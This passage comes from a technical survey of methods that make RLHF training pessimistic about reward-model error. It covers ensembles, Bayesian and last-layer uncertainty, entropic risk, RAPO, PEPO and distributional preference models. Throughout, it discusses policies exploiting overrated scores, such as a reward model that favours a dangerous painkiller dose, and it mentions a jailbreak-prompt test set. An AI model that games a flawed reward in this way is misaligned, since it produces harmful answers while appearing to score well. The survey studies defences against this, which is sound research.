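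*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by replacing each response's raw score with its rank, the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. No increasing rescaling of the scores can change this rank. The relationship between score and rank varied across the ten prompts plotted in the paper, so a fixed curve applied to the raw scores would have been more cautious on some prompts than on others. *InfAlign* then applies an exponential function to the rank $u$. To protect against attackers who sample many times and keep the most harmful response, it uses $-e^{-10u}$, which makes a rise from rank 0 to 0.1 worth about 8,000 times as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.

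The drawback is that ranks don't show how far apart scores are. A slightly clumsy answer and a lethal one both get a rank of zero if each scores below all 100 samples.

### One number in, one number out

All these functions use only a response's score, not any measure of how reliable that score is. The flat top still limits the damage from some errors. When the reward model overrates the dangerous painkiller answer by five points, training on raw scores with $\beta = 1$ raises that answer's frequency from 1% to about 7%. With the log-sigmoid and the correct answer as the reference response, the frequency rises to only 1.7%, and it could not exceed 2% however large the error.

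However, this protection depends on the response's score. An error that raises a score from 3 to 8 adds 0.05 to the transformed score, but one that raises it from −6 to −1 adds 4.7, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as it would with raw scores.

The transform maps a score of 8 to −0.0003 whether every credible reward model agrees on it or the true score could easily be −1. Training can treat the two cases differently only if it also has an estimate of how wrong the score might be.

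## Pessimism about the reward model

Pessimistic training estimates how far off each score could be and lowers the score accordingly. In the painkiller question, the faulty reward model scores the dangerous answer two points above the correct one, when it should score it three points below. If pessimistic training estimates that the dangerous answer's score could be five points too high and that the correct answer's score is reliable, it subtracts five points from the dangerous answer's score, which restores the right order. With $\beta = 1$, the dangerous answer's frequency then falls from about 7% back to about 1 in 2,000.

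A short argument explains why subtracting is a good idea in general. Let $\hat r$ be the estimated score and $r^*$ the true reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than $u$, which can vary between responses. Choose the response $\hat y$ with the highest $\hat r - u$, and let $y^*$ be the response that is really best. Then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y^*) - u(y^*) \;\ge\; r^*(y^*) - 2u(y^*)$$

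The chosen response falls short of the best one by at most $2u(y^*)$, twice the uncertainty about the best one, however uncertain the other scores are. Choosing the response with the highest $\hat r$ instead means the shortfall can be as large as $u(y^*) + u(\hat y)$, and searching for high scores tends to find responses with a large $u$. Unlike an ordinary method, a pessimistic one therefore doesn't need the reward model to be reliable on every odd response the policy might try, only on good ones.

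*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for best-of-N. The method computes a statistical lower bound for each response's score and returns the response with the highest bound. Such guarantees fail if the real error exceeds $u$, and errors that an uncertainty estimate misses entirely are a serious problem in practice.

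### Ensembles

The most common source of $u$ is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. Coste and colleagues usually train five, each on all the comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer performed worse. The five differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

For a response that the $K$ members score $r_1, \dots, r_K$, they consider three rules:

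$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The mean of the ensemble members' scores ignores disagreement among them, so it isn't pessimistic. The minimum protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. It has no setting to tune, but it can be too cautious. The third rule takes the mean and subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the developers choose.

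The last two rules work only if the members' scores share a zero point. Otherwise constant offsets between members count as disagreement and inflate the variance, even if the members agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* calls centring the scores a crucial step that people often overlook.

Ensembles also use a lot of memory and compute, since training has to load every member and run it on every response. Some versions reduce this by sharing one large network and giving each member only a small scoring head, or a small set of added weights known as a LoRA adapter.

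### Uncertainty from one reward model

A Bayesian reward model replaces the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. To build one, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, first train an ordinary reward model with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains only small matrices added to it. After training, they apply the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training loss rises as the adapter weights move away from their trained values. The data determine the weights well in directions where the loss rises steeply, but many different weights fit the comparisons about equally well in directions where it is nearly flat.

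The approximation turns this curvature into a normal distribution over the adapter weights, with the trained values at its centre and the inverse of the curvature as its covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the score changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights, each score also has a normal distribution:

$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat r(x,y),\; g^\top \Sigma\, g\big)$$

Here $g$ lists how fast the score changes as each adapter weight changes. The variance is large if the score depends heavily on weights that the data left undetermined.

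Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of either this variance or its square root, the standard deviation. The two performed about equally well in their best-of-N tests. But if all scores double, the standard deviation doubles while the variance quadruples, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one reward model may penalize uncertainty far too heavily for another.

They also combine the method with an ensemble. The combined score is the average of the members' scores, and the combined variance is the average of their variances divided by the number of members, which assumes that their errors are independent. Members trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to have independent errors. The formula also ignores the disagreement that an ensemble is meant to reveal. Five members with a variance of 4 each get a combined variance of 0.8, whether they all give the response a 6 or disagree widely.

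A simpler Bayesian method considers only the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features that the network has computed. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use

$$u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

where $e$ is the response's feature vector, $b$ is a constant, and $M$ adds up the products $e e^\top$ over all responses in the comparison data, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, the data contain 100 responses with features $(1, 0)$, and the added term is the identity matrix itself. Then a new response with features $(1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of about $0.1b$, and one with features $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of $b$, ten times as much, because no comparison ever tested the second weight.

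This calculation needs only one reward model and a matrix product. *RewardUQ* compared a similar last-layer method with ensembles and with dropout, which varies the scores by randomly switching off parts of one network. The last-layer method ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The last-layer method and the ensemble of small heads both rely on fixed features, and both improved considerably when those features came from a network already trained as a reward model.

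### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar a response is, without modelling the spread of its possible scores. They take the vector of activations at a middle layer of the reward model, which stays frozen, and train a second, smaller network to predict this vector from the prompt and response. The training examples are typical responses, sampled from the language model itself, and need no human labels. The predictor should then do well on similar responses and badly on unusual ones. Its squared error becomes the penalty:

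$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \big\| P(x,y) - T(x,y) \big\|^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's vector and $P$ is the prediction. A squared distance between activations has no natural relation to reward, so Yu and colleagues first rescale both the scores and the errors to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

The idea comes from research on exploration, where an agent gets a bonus for reaching states whose features it predicts badly. Yu and colleagues turn this bonus into a penalty.

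The predictor must fail on unusual responses, so a more accurate one isn't necessarily better. Yu and colleagues tested several designs on school mathematics problems, with 512 responses to choose from. Full-size predictors had an average error of 0.13 and led to correct answers 78–80% of the time. Lightweight ones had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 but led to correct answers 81–82% of the time. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, answers were correct at most 75% of the time.

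In one of their examples, the model was asked to compare two people's laundry loads and wrote a long, step-by-step answer that halved the wrong person's load. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the response left out the required format for the final answer. If so, the same arithmetic mistake in the usual format might have looked familiar and received a low penalty.

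### An adversary who pays to lower the score

The minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami and colleagues derive both from one problem. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible scores for a response, such as the scores from an ensemble. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to bring the average score down, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

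$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

To solve this, define a distribution $Q^*$ that reweights $p$ towards low scores:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = -\beta \log C + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

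Only the last term depends on the adversary's choice. It is never negative, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is again the entropic risk measure, with caution setting $\eta = 1/\beta$, applied to the plausible scores of a single response. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, in their model-level objective, apply it to a policy's expected return under each model.

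The ensemble rules follow from different prices and distributions. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move away from $p$, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, moving is almost free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. With $K$ members, $\tilde r$ always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus $\beta \log K$, and this gap closes as $\beta$ falls to zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the formula becomes

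$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

### Four members against one

Suppose five reward models score a response 6, 6, 6, 6 and −2, and $\beta = 0.5$, so $\lambda = 1$. Hahami and colleagues use the sample variance, which is 12.8 here and divides by $K - 1$, whereas Coste and colleagues divide by $K$. The last column shows how training with the same $\beta$ changes the odds between this response and one that all five models score 0.

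| Rule | Resulting score | Odds against a response scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4 | 6,600 times higher |
| Adversary's formula | −1.2 | 11 times lower |
| Minimum | −2 | 55 times lower |
| Mean minus variance | −8.4 | 20 million times lower |

The formula gives almost the same result as the minimum, because the −2 contributes nearly all of the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$. The variance rule gives a score far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the five members can justify such a result. The rule treats the scores as draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.6, which extends far below −2. The adversary would shift the average of that distribution to −21.2, and adding the penalty of 12.8 for the shift gives −8.4.

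Variance also ignores the direction of a disagreement. If all five members score a response 6, the variance rule gives it 6. If one member's score rises to 14, the result falls to −5.2. The mean, the minimum and the exact formula never fall when a member's score rises.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. A handful of scores gives little information about the shape of $p$, and when $\beta$ is small the exact formula depends almost entirely on the lowest score. But a variance estimated from five members is also unreliable, typically off by about 71% of the true value. The recommendation is reasonable when the members differ by much less than $\beta$, because the rules then give nearly the same result. For a split like the one in the table, the minimum or the exact formula seems safer.

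Developers can choose a much smaller $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in some training runs. Under their definition of variance, that value would give the response in the table a score of 3.4, only one point below the mean.

Hahami and colleagues give the adversary's penalty the same strength as the KL penalty for simplicity, though the two could differ. This leaves no extra setting to tune, but it also means that weakening the KL penalty makes the scores more pessimistic. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues found sufficient, $\lambda$ would be 50, or 500 times the value they used.

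Using one $\beta$ for both gives the optimal policy a simple form. Training on one member's score alone would multiply the response's reference probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Training on the mean score multiplies it by the geometric mean of these factors, and training on the adversary's formula multiplies it by their harmonic mean. A single very small factor sharply lowers a harmonic mean, so one member's very low score can outweigh the other members' scores, however high they are.

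### One response or the whole policy

All these penalties judge each response separately. Another approach is to ask how uncertain the policy's expected score is. For one prompt, the expected score is $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\Big) = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(r(y), r(y')\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average covariance between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Penalizing each response by its own variance instead gives the average variance, $\sum_y \pi(y)\, \mathrm{Var}(r(y))$, which is at least as large as the average covariance. The variance of the difference between two scores can't be negative, so their covariance is at most the average of their variances.

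Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely responses, and the error in each response's score has variance 4. If the errors are independent, the average variance is 4, but the variance of the expected score is only 0.04, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. If the error is identical for all 100 responses, nothing cancels and both variances are 4.

The smaller figure is right only for a policy that stays spread out, and training concentrates the policy on fewer responses. When the policy uses just five responses equally often, the variance of the expected score is 0.8. The variance rises to about 3.2 when one response has 90% of the probability, and to 4 when one response has all of it, at which point the two measures are equal.

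In this example, the per-response penalty has no effect on training, even though it starts out 100 times larger than the whole-policy penalty. It lowers every response's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. It affects training only when some scores are more uncertain than others. The whole-policy penalty grows as the policy concentrates on fewer responses, so it discourages putting all the probability on one response even when all the scores are equally uncertain.

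That matters because training concentrates on responses with high scores. If the 100 responses are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, the one with the highest score is overrated by about 5 points on average. The variance formula leaves out this effect because it assumes the policy was chosen before anyone saw the scores. A reliable whole-policy penalty therefore needs a multiplier large enough to cover every policy that training might select.

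Averaging over prompts shrinks the whole-policy variance further. If errors are independent from prompt to prompt, a policy that gives one fixed answer to each of a million prompts has a variance of 0.000004 in its overall score. A whole-policy penalty therefore mainly picks up errors that recur across prompts, such as a reward model's general bias toward long answers. A per-response penalty can also pick up an error on a single prompt, if the estimated uncertainty of that response's score is high.

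Zhang and colleagues built a whole-policy method from their last-layer estimate. The policy maximises its expected score under the worst plausible weights for the last layer, minus the score that the same weights give to a set of reference responses. If $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, and $\hat\phi$ holds the trained weights, the worst case is

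$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

The penalty has the same form as the uncertainty of one response, but it uses the average features of the policy's responses. Suppose that a policy gives two responses equally often, and that their features differ from the reference by $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The reward of each response is uncertain, but any error in the second weight overrates one response by as much as it underrates the other, so the whole-policy penalty is zero.

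Zhang and colleagues prove that their whole-policy method is less conservative than penalising each response, and they tested both with the same uncertainty estimate. For summaries, evaluators preferred the whole-policy version 67% of the time and the per-response version 30%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because only the whole-policy version used reference responses, which also improved the results. The full method beat a version without them by 74% to 17%.

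The worst-model objective of Fisch and colleagues also applies pessimism to the whole policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) justifies a different penalty using a similar objective, which takes the worst case over a set of plausible reward-model weights.

### Methods between the two

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee et al.) proposes variance-aware policy optimisation, which uses a whole-policy penalty in its theory and a per-response penalty in its training algorithm. The theory penalises the standard deviation of the policy's expected gain over the reference policy, assuming that errors on different responses are independent. This corresponds to the 0.04 in the example above. The algorithm instead multiplies each response's term in the KL penalty by the variance of that response's score, so the penalty for moving away from the reference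 policy is larger where the reward models disagree.

The independence assumption fits the paper's measurements poorly. If the errors were independent, the gap between two responses' scores would have about twice the variance of a single score, but across the paper's ten reward models its variance was smaller than a single score's. Part of the reason is that each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It is unclear how much correlation remains once the constant is removed.

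In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues allow any pattern of correlation in their theory, but their practical algorithm, RAPO, again uses only each response's own variance. RAPO subtracts the prompt's variance-weighted average score from each response's score, then divides the result by that response's variance. If two responses both score three points below the average and have variances of 1 and 9, RAPO gives them −3 and −0.33, so it pushes the more uncertain response down less. The variance rule with $\lambda = 1$ instead puts the more uncertain response eight points below the other.

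The variance rule treats an uncertain response as a bad one, while RAPO treats an uncertain score as weak evidence in either direction and keeps the response's probability close to what the reference policy gave it. Banerjee and colleagues compared the theory behind RAPO with the variance rule in simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses and normally distributed score errors that averaged zero for every response. The trained policy was worse than the reference in 5–7% of trials with their method, and in 16–19% with no allowance for uncertainty. With the variance rule, the figure was about the same as with no allowance when $\lambda$ was 0.1, and 20–33% when $\lambda$ was 1. These results favour RAPO if the reference policy is already sensible about uncertain responses, but staying close to the reference is less attractive if it often produces responses that are both bad and uncertain.

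Pessimism is also possible without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the human comparisons directly. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy, which can be rearranged to give the score that a policy implies for each response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

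Several policies trained with DPO therefore form an ensemble of implied reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, which trains each policy on a separate part of the comparisons. It then applies the minimum rule to each response, using the lowest score implied by any of the policies. Splitting the data makes the policies' estimates independent, which the proof requires, but each policy learns from fewer comparisons, which is why Coste and colleagues avoided splitting.

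An answer's lowest implied score corresponds to its lowest probability, after a correction that gives the policies a common zero point. Suppose no correction is needed, and one policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to one. The second answer is then the most probable, although it was not the most probable under either policy.

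To sample from this combination, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. In the example, PEPO accepts half of the draws. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that combines the policies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

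Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data only about the responses that a good policy would give, the same advantage as in the argument for subtracting $u$. Two earlier pessimistic variants of DPO have similar guarantees. One replaces the KL penalty with a stricter measure of divergence, and the other adds ordinary training on example responses. Both assume that developers know or can approximate the distribution that produced the responses in the comparison data, instead of estimating the uncertainty of individual scores. Developers often can't know or approximate that distribution when the responses came from another company's model.

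## Why the two are confused: shared formulas and mixed measurements

People confuse caution about output variability with pessimism about the reward model partly because the same formulas express both, and partly because an estimate of one kind of spread often includes some of another.

### The same formula over responses or over reward models

A risk measure reduces a spread of possible scores to a single cautious value. The coherent risk measures are an important class, and they obey four rules. Raising the possible scores never lowers the value. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the value, and doubling every score doubles it. Two gambles taken together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. Rigter and colleagues rely on a standard theorem which says that every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case average:

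$$\rho(Z) = \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_z P(z)\, w(z)\, z$$

This is the dual form, where $Z$ is the uncertain score and $P$ gives its original probabilities. An adversary picks the weights $w$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{W}$, and the reweighted probabilities must sum to one. For CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$, the only other limit is that no probability may rise more than fivefold.

Suppose a score is 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1, for an average of 3. Under the fivefold limit, the adversary raises the probability of −6 to 0.5, and the value falls to −1. The two numbers could be the scores of a policy that usually answers well but occasionally terribly. They could also be ten reward models' scores for a single response, with nine models giving it 4 and one −6. The value is −1 in both cases, and someone could fairly call either calculation robust.

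But the adversary changes a different probability in each case. When the numbers are scores for different responses, it sets the policy's probability of giving the terrible response to one half and leaves every score unchanged. When they are different reward models' scores for a single response, it keeps that response fixed and sets the credence in the one model whose score differs from the rest to one half.

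Developers can compute a language model's response probabilities exactly, so reweighting the responses protects against an error that doesn't occur. (Reweighting the prompts does protect against a possible error, since users may ask hard questions more often than those questions appear in the training data.) Reweighting the responses can even make a wrong score more harmful. Suppose the reward model scores the dangerous painkiller dose two points above the correct answer. The adversary then puts more probability on the correct answers because they have the low scores, and training tries to improve this worst case by replacing them with the dangerous dose.

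The pooled CVaR of Rigter and colleagues penalizes both output variability and model uncertainty, because the pool includes the disagreement between models. In an example with a fixed set of past data, it rules out an action far outside the data, where the predicted reward is high but unreliable. It also ranks an action with steady results above one with a higher average and more scatter. A single reward model adds no disagreement to the pool, so the same risk measure applied to its scores penalizes only output variability.

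The exponential formula isn't coherent, since doubling the scores doesn't double its value. It has a similar worst-case form, though, in which the adversary pays for reweighting instead of facing a limit. Here a logarithm decides which caution the training applies. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a reward model to predict a distribution of ratings for each response, then uses this utility as the reward:

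$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

The pessimistic score of Hahami and colleagues is $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, this score and Dorka's utility rank any two responses in the same order, because each is an increasing function of the other. They can still favour different policies, because training averages over responses. If there is no uncertainty about any response's reward $r$, the pessimistic score equals $r$, and training on it is neutral about output variability. Dorka's utility becomes $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which is concave in $r$, so training on it is averse to output variability.

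With $\lambda = 0.5$, a policy that scores 4 nine times in ten and −6 otherwise averages 3.0 under the pessimistic score and −2.13 under Dorka's utility. A policy that always scores 2.5 gets 2.5 and −0.29, respectively. The variable policy therefore ranks higher under the pessimistic score but lower under Dorka's utility.

### What the measured spreads contain

A reward model can report a spread directly, as an extra output. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built one called URM, which predicts the mean and variance of the ratings a response would get for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They interpret the variance as randomness in human preferences. URM learns it by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible. For a group of similar responses with ratings $R$ and predicted mean $\mu$, the best-fitting variance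 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mu)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mu\big)^2$$

The second term is the reward model's error. If the ratings have a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is two points too high, the best-fitting variance is 5, and only a fifth of it comes from the ratings.

The mixing is worse on unfamiliar material, where no ratings constrain the variance. Lou and colleagues tested URM on products of random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, and the variance was much larger than on ordinary examples. The three answers they print are all correct, so raters who checked them with a calculator would have little to disagree about, and the extra variance must come mostly from unfamiliarity.

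Changing the training loss changes what the predicted variance measures. Lou and colleagues also trained URM by drawing a score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. On average, that penalty equals the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance, so shrinking the predicted variance always lowers the average penalty, however much the ratings vary. The predicted variance became very small during training, and Lou and colleagues think that what remains indicates how familiar the input is. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, against 91.7 for the maximum-likelihood version. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the model whose variance is less informative about the raters.

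URME, an ensemble of three URMs with different random seeds, measures uncertainty by the largest gap between its members' scores. That gap comes mostly from limited data and the randomness of training. With unlimited ratings of the relevant responses, the members should converge on the same average, even for a response that half the raters love and half hate. The variance output would instead converge on the spread of the raters' scores. Both measures rose in the arithmetic test, so that result doesn't distinguish them.

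The variance is still useful in practice. When Lou and colleagues trained a policy on URM's scores, the policy beat the starting model 60.2% of the time. Penalising responses whose variance exceeded a threshold raised this win rate at all three thresholds they tried. The gain could have come from avoiding responses that divide raters or from avoiding unfamiliar ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* describes URM's variance as ambiguity in human data, but lists penalising it as a remedy for reward hacking, alongside Bayesian reward models. If the variance measured only rater disagreement, penalising it would be an odd way to prevent reward hacking, because raters may agree completely that a hacked response is bad.

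Dorka estimates the spread with quantile regression. For the 5% quantile, the loss penalizes predicting too high 19 times as heavily as predicting too low, so the best prediction is a value that 5% of the ratings fall below. The model fits 19 such quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 rated qualities.

Dorka says the method models aleatoric uncertainty. But it fits a linear regression on features from a frozen network, so its quantiles also reflect real differences in quality that those features miss. Dorka leaves it to future work to train on conflicting ratings of the same response.

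Dorka's method of combining the qualities also hides some conflicts. The model takes a weighted average of the qualities' 5% quantiles, then of their 10% quantiles, and so on. If a response is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, every combined quantile is 0.5. The combined distribution then has no spread, even though the two scores are completely opposed.

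### How well calibrated the estimates are

Pessimism requires uncertainty estimates of roughly the right size. *RewardUQ* tests whether ensembles, dropout and a last-layer method produce them. Each method puts an interval around every score, and the intervals for two responses give a range for the probability that one beats the other. If the scores are 1 and 0, each with an interval of ±1, the true gap could range from −1 to 3, and the probability that the first response beats the second from 27% to 95%.

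On RewardBench, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the ranges missed the frequencies by less than one point. The second error can be low even when the ranges are too wide to be informative, because a range counts as wrong only if it excludes the observed frequency. A range from 0 to 100% would have no error. The researchers had also set limits on both kinds of error when they chose each method's settings on separate validation data.

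*RewardUQ* therefore ranks the methods by a score that rewards intervals narrow enough to separate a good response from a bad one and penalises confident mistakes. Gains in this score diminished as models got larger. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, although its calibration plots show that small models are also slightly overconfident at high confidence levels.

These tests use benchmark answers. The paper excludes policy training by design, and responses drift away from such answers during that training, so good calibration on these tests is necessary but far from sufficient for effective pessimism.

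The training labels can make calibration worse. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary comparison data give a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They suggest training on graded labels instead, for example by asking an AI labeller how confident it is.

### Rater disagreement and hidden context

Raters can disagree about a response even when the policy gives it every time and the reward model has no uncertainty about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this disagreement to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater was applying.

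Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed values. Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly that DPL doesn't model uncertainty from limited data. Even with infinite data, the predicted distributions needn't shrink to single numbers.

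They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. At first the reward models could predict the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to elicit bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. For risk-averse scoring, they used the 1% quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean.

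| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value DPL, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

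For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If a harmful response has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and a refusal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their 1% quantiles are −3.65 and −2.33, so the refusal ranks higher. The harmful response has the larger spread because it does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness.

The ten-value model did substantially better than the ordinary model trained on the same data, choosing wrongly on 25 pairs rather than 47. The normal-distribution version chose wrongly on only nine fewer pairs than the ordinary model. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how reward models ranked existing responses and didn't train a policy. They consider it ideal to train two reward models and combine them explicitly, which developers can do if they know which standard each rater applied. DPL is for cases where nobody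 recorded the standard.

### Safety measure or bias towards blandness

Dorka argues for penalising responses that divide raters, because training on average scores can lead a policy to produce them and even occasional bad experiences put users off. In Dorka's experiment, policies trained with and without the cautious utility had similar average scores, but the one trained with it had higher values for the lowest quantiles. Dorka reports this as fewer extremely negative responses. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, and a response's low quantiles describe its harshest predicted ratings, not how often the policy answers badly.

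The objection is that people seldom disagree about refusals and vague answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Ordinary preference learning already tends to leave that information out, because comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not how strongly.

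Penalising disagreement could make this better or worse, depending on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose that, compared with leaving the grant out, mentioning it lowers the score by one point for each high-income user and raises it by ten for each low-income user. Two ways of assigning scores fit these preferences equally well.

| | High-income user | Low-income user | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
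| Zero = grant left out: mention it | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Zero = grant left out: leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero = each user's preferred answer: mention it | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero = each user's preferred answer: leave it out | 0 | −10 | −10 |

If leaving the grant out is assigned zero utility for every user, mentioning it is the divisive response, and a low-quantile rule selects the response that omits it. If each user's preferred answer is assigned zero utility instead, leaving the grant out is divisive, and the same rule selects the response that mentions it. Distributional preference learning (DPL) avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the two utilities in a comparison vary independently, as if different people had judged the two responses. Ratings on a common scale reduce the problem if raters use the scale in the same way.

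A very low quantile also lets small groups veto a response. At the 1% quantile, strong objections from 2% of raters are enough. That may be right when raters object that the response helps someone commit a crime, but it is a poor rule when they object to a political opinion or a style of humour. The jailbreak test is a favourable case for the penalty because half the labels were about harm. Its helpfulness column doesn't show whether the penalty makes answers bland, because it measures agreement with individual labels, and an answer can match those while leaving out what a minority needs. The penalty is best seen as a safety measure where low ratings mean harm, and as a bias towards inoffensive answers elsewhere.

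### Telling which caution a method applies

A method's name seldom settles which caution it applies, but three questions usually do.

| Method | What is random? | What would shrink the spread? | Can the penalty reverse the order of two responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave transform of one reward model's score | Which prompt arrives and which response the policy samples | Training the policy to answer more consistently | No |
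| Minimum or variance penalty over an ensemble | Which reward model is right | More comparisons that include such responses | Yes |
| Low quantile of predicted ratings | Which rater judges the response, and by what standard | Telling the reward model who is asking or which standard applies | Yes |

The easiest question to check is whether a penalty can reverse the order of two responses, because only a penalty that uses a second number, such as a variance, can do so. To find out whether that number reflects the reward model's ignorance or disagreement among raters, developers can collect many more ratings of the same kinds of response and retrain. URM's variance should then fall sharply on multiplication problems but stay high on a divisive political joke.

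Some methods belong in more than one row of the table. Dorka's utility can reverse the order of two responses when their predicted ratings differ in spread. When the ratings have no spread, it can't reverse the order, but it still penalises a policy whose answers vary in quality.

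## Protection against reward hacking

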